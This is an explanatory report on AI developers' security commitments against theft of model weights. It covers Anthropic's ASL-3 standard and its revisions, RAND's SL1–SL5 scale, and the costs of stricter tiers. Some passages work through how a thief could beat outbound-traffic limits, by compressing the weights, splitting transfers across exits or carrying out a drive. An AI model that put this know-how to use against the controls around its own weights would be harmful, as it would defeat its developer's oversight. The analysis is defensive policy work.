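# Security commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks and how they are revised when compliance is costly

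## What do AI developers promise about protecting their models from theft?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards they will put in place when their models have particular dangerous abilities. In these frameworks, they promise to protect their models against more capable thieves as the models become more dangerous. Developers write these promises themselves and can change them, though laws such as California's SB 53 now add some requirements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its promises several times. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to stop, and in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to provide certain protections regardless of what its competitors do.

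### What a thief gets

Protecting an AI model from theft means protecting a very large file. A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of numbers, called model weights, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Training is expensive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of using a trained model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the file therefore avoids almost all of the cost. The thief still has to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

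Theft raises concerns about misuse as well as money. When people use a model through an app, it runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These protections don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a developer is less able to monitor use and misuse once others hold the weights. A stolen copy does keep the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, because that habit is stored in the weights. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) concedes that users who hold the weights could probably remove such safeguards easily by fine-tuning, which is a further round of training on new examples.

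A developer also cannot recall a file once it has been copied. Citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Model weights are easier to protect in one respect, because a terabyte of data is too much for anyone to memorize and repeat. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND follow-up, points out that knowledge about training is held in documents, code and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. A developer can keep the weights in a few places, monitor who accesses them and notice when a large amount of data starts to leave.

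### If the model can do this, then

Most of these promises are conditional. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must either have specified safeguards in place or hold something back.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. To assess a new model, Anthropic's staff would test a version without the usual safety training, on the assumption that misusers might get around that training or steal the weights. Unless the company could show that the model fell well short of the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

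Two kinds of safeguards were then required. Deployment safeguards, such as filters, keep customers from misusing the model. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, and this threshold required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

If the filters were not ready, Anthropic could withdraw the model from customers and offer a weaker one instead. Withdrawing a model does not protect it from theft, because the weights remain on a server, so the fallback for security was stricter. Anthropic could approve a quick substitute that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no substitute would do, it promised to delete the weights. It also promised not to train any model of comparable or greater ability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic added that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary",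 which is believable, since a company has a strong reason to find a substitute before deleting a model that was expensive to train.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, has drafted a template for developers who want such a policy. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* requires a developer that cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation to halt further frontier development until it can.

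The template also recommends different levels of security for different abilities. For a model that helps with chemical or biological weapons, METR suggests security against most cybercriminals and insiders. For one that can automate AI research, it suggests security against the best hacking units of nation states. The reasoning is that a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that tutors beginners, but might go to great lengths to steal one that does the work of an AI laboratory. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025, when it left state programmes that specifically target the company outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The security a developer promises therefore depends heavily on its own judgement of how much its model would help particular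 attackers.

### The thieves, and a scale for them

A security promise makes sense only in relation to a particular kind of attacker. Opportunists try known tricks on many targets and give up when those tricks fail. Criminal groups choose a victim and can work on it for months. Corporate spies want a competitor's secrets. Insiders, such as employees, already have some access and may act out of a grudge, for a bribe or under threat. States have intelligence agencies, legal cover and intercepted communications, and they can be very patient.

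RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of the cost figures above, turns these types into a scale. It describes five sizes of attack and, for each, defines a Security Level (SL1 to SL5) as the protection a system needs to withstand it.

| Level | Attack that the system should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals who spray attacks at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
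| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic, moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
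| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The researchers also asked experts how likely each type of attacker would be to succeed at particular steps against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The experts put the chance of successfully bribing an insider at no more than 20 percent for an amateur, 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate, and more than 80 percent for a top-priority state operation. Most criminals would have at most a 20 percent chance of planting an agent among the company's job candidates, while a standard state operation would succeed about half the time. These figures are rounded expert opinion, and each covers one useful step towards stealing the weights, not the whole theft. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

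SL3 covers both foreign ransomware gangs and disgruntled researchers inside the company. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer that keeps out the gang but ignores the researcher has not reached SL3. State attacks also vary in scale. The leading cyber powers can each mount an SL4-sized operation more than a hundred times a year, but an SL5-sized one only rarely.

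RAND listed sample measures for every level as guidance, with no certification for those who adopt them, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The scale has still become the common way to describe security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) attempts to set a standard for data centres based on the top level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some of the most dangerous capabilities.

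### Where the promises came from

The first round of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would give access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The head of the National Security Agency, Paul Nakasone, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

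This was a loose security standard. It covered only models more powerful than any released at the time. Companies had to protect model weights from insiders only as well as they already protected their most valuable trade secrets, so a company that was careless with its secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still comply. No company had to do more as its models grew more dangerous, and none promised to stop any activity if it fell short.

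The if-then idea filled that gap in September 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published the general proposal, though Anthropic says it had designed its own policy in the spirit of METR's framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a developer was carrying out its commitments, and it wanted some assurance that changes to a policy would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

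In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea with METR later explained its purpose. The hope was that a company that had publicly declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would work very hard to build them. The author calls this a forcing function and adds that it never depended on ironclad commitments, since embarrassment at falling short would be enough.

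OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish similar frameworks. Anthropic says its own policy helps satisfy both the White House and Seoul pledges.

### Saying it, keeping it, and keeping it when it hurts

Three questions about a developer's security promises need different evidence: what it promised, whether it does what it promised, and whether it drops or weakens the promise once compliance becomes expensive.

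The wording of these commitments is public, though the important part may be in a footnote. For example, Anthropic's 2025 definition of which insiders count was in a footnote.

It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic complies, because they mostly depend on what the company chooses to publish. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the safeguards met the standard. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

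The record of revisions shows whether a commitment survives, but a revision can also make conduct that broke the old rule comply with the new one. A small example from outside security is Anthropic's disclosure in October 2024 that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the lapse. But the same delay would not have broken the new rule, so someone checking only for compliance would have reached different conclusions before and after the update, though nothing about the testing had changed.

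Rewriting a policy takes little notice. Under the 2026 version the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy eight times:

- **19 September 2023, version 1.0.** Anthropic publishes the original policy, with the promise to pause.
- **15 October 2024, version 2.0.** It replaces detailed ASL-3 requirements with broader outcomes, and clarifies which attackers the tier covers.
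- **31 March 2025, version 2.1.** It adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, splits its AI research threshold in two, and drops a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance.
- **14 May 2025, version 2.2.** It excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders whom a state has compromised, from the ASL-3 Security Standard.
- **24 February 2026, version 3.0.** It rewrites the whole policy and separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, which it no longer commits to follow unilaterally.
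- **2 April to 8 July 2026, versions 3.1 to 3.4.** It makes four smaller revisions, mostly to capability thresholds and to the rules for its Risk Reports, the periodic public assessments that came in with version 3.0.

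## What did Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard require?

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to every Claude model until May 2025, and its security measures aimed to stop opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was the first level that Anthropic expected to be hard to meet. In its original policy, Anthropic described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. They took effect twenty months after that policy, and Anthropic had rewritten most of them by then.

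### Which thieves it had to stop

Each version defined the standard by the attackers it should stop. In 2023 Anthropic made a weaker promise about state attackers than about non-state attackers. In version 2.0, a year later, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers it meant. Version 2.1 kept that text word for word.

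| Attacker | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024, March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker groups, terrorists, industrial spies | "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" | In scope, along with hacktivists and organised cybercrime |
| About ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| States using broad, untargeted attacks | Could not succeed "without significant expense" | In scope |
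| States that single out Anthropic | Could not succeed "without significant expense" | Out of scope |
| Anthropic's own employees | Absent from the definition, though the listed controls included a programme against insiders | In scope, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |

Whether the standard covers a state attack depends on the technique. It covers a state that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not one that recruits an Anthropic employee or builds a new sequence of attack steps just for Anthropic. The ten or so excluded groups are those that can build such sequences from zero-day flaws, which are faults still unknown to the software's maker.

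The 2024 list is close to the set of attackers that RAND placed at SL3, and it is easier to interpret than "non-state attackers". But the 2023 policy had promised "some defense against state-level attackers", and after October 2024 the standard no longer covered a state that specifically targeted Claude. The earlier promise was vague, since Anthropic never put a figure on "significant expense".

Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected tests to show that the model added little to their abilities. At the time, it had no threshold for help to state weapons programmes, so nobody could say what result would count against that expectation. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold that a model would cross by substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams.

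### From listed controls to outcomes

Besides naming attackers, Anthropic's 2023 policy listed controls in an appendix, most of them worded with "must" or "should". Anthropic would keep sensitive weights in central, restricted storage, and staff would access them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Staff computers would run only approved software. The insider-threat programme would require more than one person to approve sensitive steps. Anthropic would track every software component it used, sweep its premises for intrusions, limit the number of queries each set of credentials could run, set decoys to expose intruders, and fund a permanent team to attack its own defences. In the body of the policy, it also promised to share training techniques only with staff who needed them.

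Anthropic based the list on a draft of RAND's report on securing model weights, and promised a fuller list of the measures it had implemented once RAND published the report. RAND did so in May 2024, but in October Anthropic replaced the list with four criteria instead of extending it. Anthropic said it wanted to be able to change its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. On the same day, it published a longer description of the controls it planned, many of them already in place, and labelled it "non-binding". The need-to-know rules for training techniques moved to this description.

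These are the four criteria.

- Threat modelling. Anthropic had to work out which attackers threatened which assets and by what routes, using tools such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and had to plan how it would revise the result.
- Security frameworks. Anthropic had to follow industry-standard frameworks and extend them where necessary. This covered access to the weights, the hardware and software used to build models, monitoring, published guidance and staffing (it expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security).
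- Audits. Anthropic had to develop plans for auditing its security programme and for sharing the findings with its own management. It expected these to include independent checks of the threat model, sampling of controls to see if they worked, and attacks by outside experts.
- Third-party environments. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the other criteria on a partner's computers, such as those of a cloud company.

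The wording changed along with the structure. Anthropic had previously said it "must" store weights centrally, but under the second criterion it said it expected its programme to include encryption, physical security and the other measures.

Outside readers disagreed about the change. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that the new requirements for safeguards against misuse amounted to a promise to make a good case later. He doubted that the policy would pass the "LeCun test", which asks whether a policy would be enough if adopted by a company whose leaders doubt the catastrophic risks, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does. One commenter found the security standard too vague for the same reason. Another replied that it had become more precise on the most important points, whom to defend against and how to check the defences.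 The first commenter then changed their mind, reasoning that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste resources.

Anthropic's later experience supports that argument. In 2025, Anthropic singled out a limit on how fast data can leave its systems as its most unusual control. That limit was neither on the 2023 list nor in the 2024 plan. A company bound to the old list would have had to do everything on it before turning to the newer control.

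Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy works best when staff can recognise a breach, and a list of controls helps them do that. An engineer can tell whether the weights are in central storage and report it if they are not, but would find it much harder to report that the company is not "highly protected".

### What triggered it

Under the 2023 policy, ASL-3 applied to a model that either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic set the threshold for the second condition at a 50 percent success rate on tasks such as writing a simple worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine.

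Anthropic had to have the security in place before it trained such a model, so it needed to predict when a model would reach that point. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could therefore reach about two-thirds of the dangerous level before the next. If a test triggered a warning, Anthropic would pause training until the security was in place.

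Anthropic later dropped the sixfold margin. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and concluded that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. Under the new version, a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a model prompted a full assessment.

Anthropic also dropped self-replication as a trigger, having decided that the abilities it had first described did not call for ASL-3, and added AI research. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress, would need at least ASL-3 security. In version 2.0 Anthropic added that it expected to need protection against states too, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Under version 2.1, dramatic acceleration called for ASL-4, which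 would protect against states, while the automated researcher needed only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

The case for excluding targeted state attacks does not apply to a model that can replace AI researchers because, by METR's reasoning, a state might go to great lengths to steal such a model.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of the weapons threshold. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3. But that model had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next top model. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike anything they had tested before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)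 explains that Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out.

Anthropic called the step precautionary, and it did begin the work before it had to. By launch, however, its policy all but required the step, because a model was treated as having crossed the threshold if Anthropic could not rule that out. Anthropic said when it announced the step that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not reach the threshold.

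### If Anthropic fell short

The consequences of not meeting the standard in time also changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model passed the threshold before the security was ready, it would immediately lock down access to the weights and involve its chief executive and head of information security, who would consider whether the danger justified deleting the weights. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

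From October 2024, Anthropic's policy set a fixed order of fallbacks if it could not meet the standard, starting with a substitute measure and ending with deletion of the model. In the meantime, Anthropic would not train comparable models, which it defined as those with at least as much effective compute as the model in question. It would also monitor new models during training to detect any that were catching up with that model. Anthropic could resume training once it met the security standard, even if its filters against misuse were unfinished.

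The written policy now committed executives to deletion, when previously they had only said they would consider it. But whether they had to do it depended largely on whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged a substitute good enough. The two only had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The same two people initially judged whether Anthropic had met the standard, based on a Safeguards Report in which staff documented the measures and argued that they were sufficient. Anthropic would repeat the approval at least once a year. The policy made it likely, but did not guarantee, that they would seek outside opinions before high-stakes decisions.

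Stein-Perlman summarized the protocol as little more than "CEO and RSO [Responsible Scaling Officer] decide". A commenter under his post asked why the decision did not go to the board or the Trust, which would be more independent, and guessed that Anthropic thought them too slow or too poorly informed. The question matters more because the officer also settled the meaning of ambiguous wording and received staff reports of non-compliance, although reports about the officer's own conduct could go to board members. An employee who thought Anthropic had fallen short of the standard would therefore normally report this to one of the two people who had declared it met.

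### What Anthropic built

Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Version 2.2 had taken effect eight days earlier, so the standard that came into force covered only basic insiders, those without access to the systems that process the weights.

In its report, Anthropic considered six routes of attack: staff devices, suppliers' software and services, physical break-ins and coercion, cloud systems, the expansion of limited access, and the removal of data. It had added more than 100 controls against them and described four in some detail.

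The first is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account must also deceive or compromise someone else.

Anthropic also uses allowlisting on staff devices, so that only software it has approved can run. The more usual approach, blocking programs known to be harmful, fails against new ones. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its detection software, stops "less sophisticated malware".

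Anthropic's change management rules make it harder to slip a malicious change into the systems that protect the weights. For repositories containing weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a named team responsible for critical parts. To save time, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

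The fourth control limits outbound traffic. It does not try to keep the thief out, but exploits the size of what the thief wants.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. Copying them out at 100 megabytes per second would take 10,000 seconds, which is under 3 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabyte per second, it would take about 11.6 days. Anthropic published neither the size of Claude's weights nor its actual limit on the transfer rate.

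The transfer time is the file's size divided by the connection speed, and the defence works if Anthropic notices before the transfer finishes. If its staff can reliably spot and stop a suspicious transfer within one day, any limit below about 11.6 megabytes per second would be enough for this file, and a faster response would allow a higher limit.

A thief might store each number less precisely, which could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cut the transfer time from 11.6 days to 2.9. Sending the data through ten separate exits, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, would reduce the original 11.6 days to about 28 hours, so the limit has to cover total traffic across all exits. A limit on network traffic also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive.

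Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. In May 2025 they were not yet low enough to make undetected theft very difficult for an attacker already deep inside its systems, but it expected them to reach that level over time. It reported that setting limits was still useful because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

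Anthropic also acknowledged other unfinished work. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which means some people or systems remained outside the rules, and it said it was not claiming total assurance. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company still considered itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers and aimed to fix that by the time it needed ASL-4.

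### What an outsider could check

Some of the secrecy that keeps outsiders from checking Anthropic's compliance is reasonable, because a thief who knew the traffic limit could copy the model weights slowly enough to stay under it. The table shows what Anthropic made public and what readers had to take on trust.

| Requirement | Public | Resting on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope | The full list, with every revision | How Anthropic classifies a real attacker |
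| Trigger | The thresholds and summaries of test results | The judgement that a model falls well short |
| Threat modelling | The six routes of attack | Whether the full analysis misses anything |
| Security frameworks | Certifications, and descriptions of the main controls | The traffic limit, and how many exceptions remain |
| Audits | The fact that outside firms reviewed the early design and suggested improvements | What they found, and whether Anthropic fixed it |
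| Third-party environments | A list of controls that partners must have | Whether each partner has them |

The certifications are the strongest outside evidence, because several required an independent audit. Anthropic listed SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and two others. But these are general standards that many companies meet, and none certifies that a company can stop a crime syndicate from stealing a model. One commenter on the 2024 policy had already called its list of frameworks a "grab bag" and thought SOC 2 didn't belong beside the more demanding NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US government's standards agency.

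Anthropic also promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Safeguards Report existed and reached the right people without judging whether its conclusion was correct.

Stein-Perlman wanted stronger outside audits. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that no third party could yet carry them out, so they were not a real option. Someone from METR answered that laboratories' willingness to share information limited outside oversight more than METR's expertise or capacity did. Both commenters were talking mainly about testing models, where METR has experience, and a security audit would need different skills. But the point about access applies even more strongly to security, because outsiders can at least use a released model without a laboratory's help.

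The last row of the table is disputed. Claude runs partly on computers belonging to large cloud companies, some of which compete with Anthropic in AI. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a 2025 post by the user Habryka on the forum LessWrong, points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams and argues that it must therefore hold against the cloud companies themselves. Habryka thought it probably did not, because most of the protections Anthropic had recommended for such data centres in its own paper were not yet standard practice there.

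This is a demanding reading. It is unclear from Anthropic's list of attackers whether a business partner with physical control of the machines counts as an espionage team, and Habryka inferred the state of the data centres from the paper without having inspected any. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf in the same discussion wrote that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where its models run, with no exceptions for cloud companies, but that they could not discuss specific partnerships. Under the fourth criterion Anthropic had to document how its partners met the standard, but it had not promised to publish the documents.

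## What does it cost to meet a security tier?

To meet a stricter security tier, a developer has to hire security staff and buy equipment. Its researchers work more slowly because they lose free access to the models they study, and it has fewer places to run those models. If the protections are late, it may also have to hold back training or a release. Only the staff and equipment appear in a security budget, and they may not be the largest burden.

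### Staff and equipment

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. At a company of 1,000, that is 50 to 100 people. If each cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads (an assumed figure), the team would cost $20 million to $40 million a year. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

Anthropic attached no budget to this expectation. It also counted "security-adjacent work", which could cover an engineer who spends part of the week on login systems, so outsiders would struggle to check the share of staff even if they knew everyone's job title. The share also leaves out outside testers, special hardware and buildings.

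RAND suggested a similar team for SL3, with at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. The 5 percent figure is larger once a company has more than 480 employees. For SL4, RAND suggested about 100 people or more. A company with 4,000 employees would already need 200 for SL3, so moving to SL4 would change the expertise it needs more than the size of its team. SL3 calls for at least one person with hands-on experience of hackers at the level of capable states, and SL4 for at least ten. SL4 also calls for specialists who can find unknown flaws in software used around the world. Such people are presumably much harder to hire than ordinary security engineers.

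RAND estimated the cost of attacks at each level, but for defences it wrote only that the cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next.

### Slower research

Many defences against outsiders, such as encrypted disks, prompt software updates and physical security keys, take a researcher only a few minutes a week. Defences against insiders are more burdensome because they restrict the people who do the research.

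Researchers train a model further, test it and look inside it, and the usual software for this work lets them read the whole weights file. Anyone who can read the whole file can copy it. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally, therefore fail its SL3 benchmark. It offered three replacements:

- **Approved functions.** Researchers use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that sends the model text and returns its answer. An unusual experiment may need a new function, and therefore a new review.
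- **Limited output.** Researchers run any code they like in a secure environment, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on computers with no outside connection, and guards or scanners keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

An output limit protects the weights less as more people receive an allowance. RAND gives the example of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove them, but fifty working together would need only 20 months. RAND also advised developers to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the file or less, by storing the numbers less precisely or taking only part of the model. With a tenth of the file, one researcher would need about eight years and fifty would need about two months.

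The allowance also hinders legitimate research. For example, if a model has 80 layers and produces 8,000 numbers in each layer for every token it reads, recording all of them for a 1,000-token text takes about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which is more than the month's allowance. The researcher can analyse the recording inside the secure environment and take out only the results, but someone first has to build the tools to do this.

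Second-person checks also slow work down. In RAND's SL3 benchmark, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND warned "may introduce a significant delay". A check is useful only if the reviewer reads and understands the code, so it takes time from someone skilled enough to have their own research to do. Waiting matters because researchers often choose their next experiment after seeing the result of the last. Someone who makes eight requests a day and waits half an hour for each spends four hours waiting, though they can do other work for some of that time. At SL4, RAND recommends that changes to the code controlling access to the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have a chance to spot a malicious one. A researcher whose experiment depends on such a change then gets at most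 one attempt a day.

Under compartmentalised access, staff see only the parts of the work they need. This prevents one bribed employee from taking everything, but it also means that a colleague in another team may not recognise a failed experiment as one they have already solved. The problem is worse when a company wants to protect its research ideas as well as its weights, because it must then restrict what researchers tell each other. RAND's 2026 follow-up identified 44 ways to steal such ideas.

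On an isolated network, nobody can look up an error message online or download a software package. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires outside data to wait in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening and human review. Remote offices can join the network only if they meet the same physical rules as the data centre, including restricted entry and shielding against electronic eavesdropping.

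RAND asked the 32 experts it interviewed how much these security measures would slow research. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The experts' estimates varied widely, and they disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For SL3, RAND settled on caps of 100 people with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and nearly painless and others considered ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

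Anthropic has since adopted output limits, which is some evidence that research can continue under them. But its limits were still loose in May 2025, so they do not show how much tight limits would hinder research.

Even a modest slowdown in research can cost a developer more than the payroll for added security staff. If security checks took up a tenth of the time of 500 researchers at a company of 1,000, the company would in effect lose 50 researchers. That is as many people as it would add to security under the low end of Anthropic's staffing estimate. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and a developer could reduce the time lost. RAND thought that well-designed interfaces could ease much of the trade-off, and Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes.

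Relaxing insider controls to speed up research also weakens protection against outsiders. A criminal who takes over a researcher's laptop has the researcher's access, and RAND pointed out that insider controls reduce the risk from outsiders who masquerade as insiders. These controls are expensive, so cost is a plausible but unproven motive for Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude insiders with access to the weights from its security commitments.

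### Fewer places to run the model

Developers rent much of their computing power, and each higher security level narrows their choice of cloud services. RAND accepted ordinary cloud data centres for SL2. For SL3 it called for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and machines not shared with other organisations. For SL4 it called for at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 requirements, though a more specialised service might.

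There are good reasons to avoid shared machines. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 25 "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. On some, the testers could see information about other customers or break out of their own section of a shared server. In the worst case, they ran code in the space of another customer, a second account they had set up themselves. The providers fixed the flaws.

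These findings apply less to the largest developers. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading laboratories rent whole machines and generally give the operator only read access to its own systems. This removes the risk from other customers sharing the machine but not the risk from the operator, and a developer that adds a supplier still has to check the supplier's staff, subcontractors and software. When chips are scarce, a strict security standard may rule out the ones that are available.

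SL5 would limit how developers can spread training across sites. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep each isolated area that handles weights, called a Weight Enclave, within a single building. Any transfer between enclaves above a set speed would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Data centres that train a model together normally exchange updates over fast connections, so this rule might make such training infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead synchronise once a day by moving storage devices between them.

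Security features are also simpler and cheaper to install when a data centre is first built, and sometimes impossible to add later, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS. The paper warned that the data centres now under construction were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Developers are therefore already making some of their SL4 and SL5 decisions, even if unintentionally.

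### Delay

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, the company might have to delay training every comparable model. The length of the delay would depend on how long the missing measures took to build.

RAND estimated in 2024 that most of its urgent recommendations, such as reducing the number of people with access to weights and starting insider-threat programmes, would take about a year if companies made them a priority, and that the critical measures against the most capable attackers might take five years. Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment of a model after six months of accumulated improvements. A company that waited for a bad test result before building these protections could have to pause for a year or more. Starting early avoids the pause, but the company may pay for protection that its models turn out not to need.

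Security can interrupt work even after a company has met the standard. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, another policy paper, notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an intrusion. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, shutting down 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million, a large expense when an intrusion is only suspected. At SL4, RAND addressed this by giving the security team what it called "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from developers, product managers and company leaders, including a veto over product decisions.

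### From SL3 to SL5

RAND's sample measures show how the demands grow.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving | Limits on some ways of reaching the weights | Hardware limits on every connection, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year | Rarely leaves the isolated network, and only after several people approve |
| Hosting | Dedicated machines, possibly in a cloud | Physically separate setup, probably beyond standard cloud services | Fully isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that do not yet exist |
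| People near the weights | Screening every six months | No phones or laptops near the weights | Nobody works alone; armed guards |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

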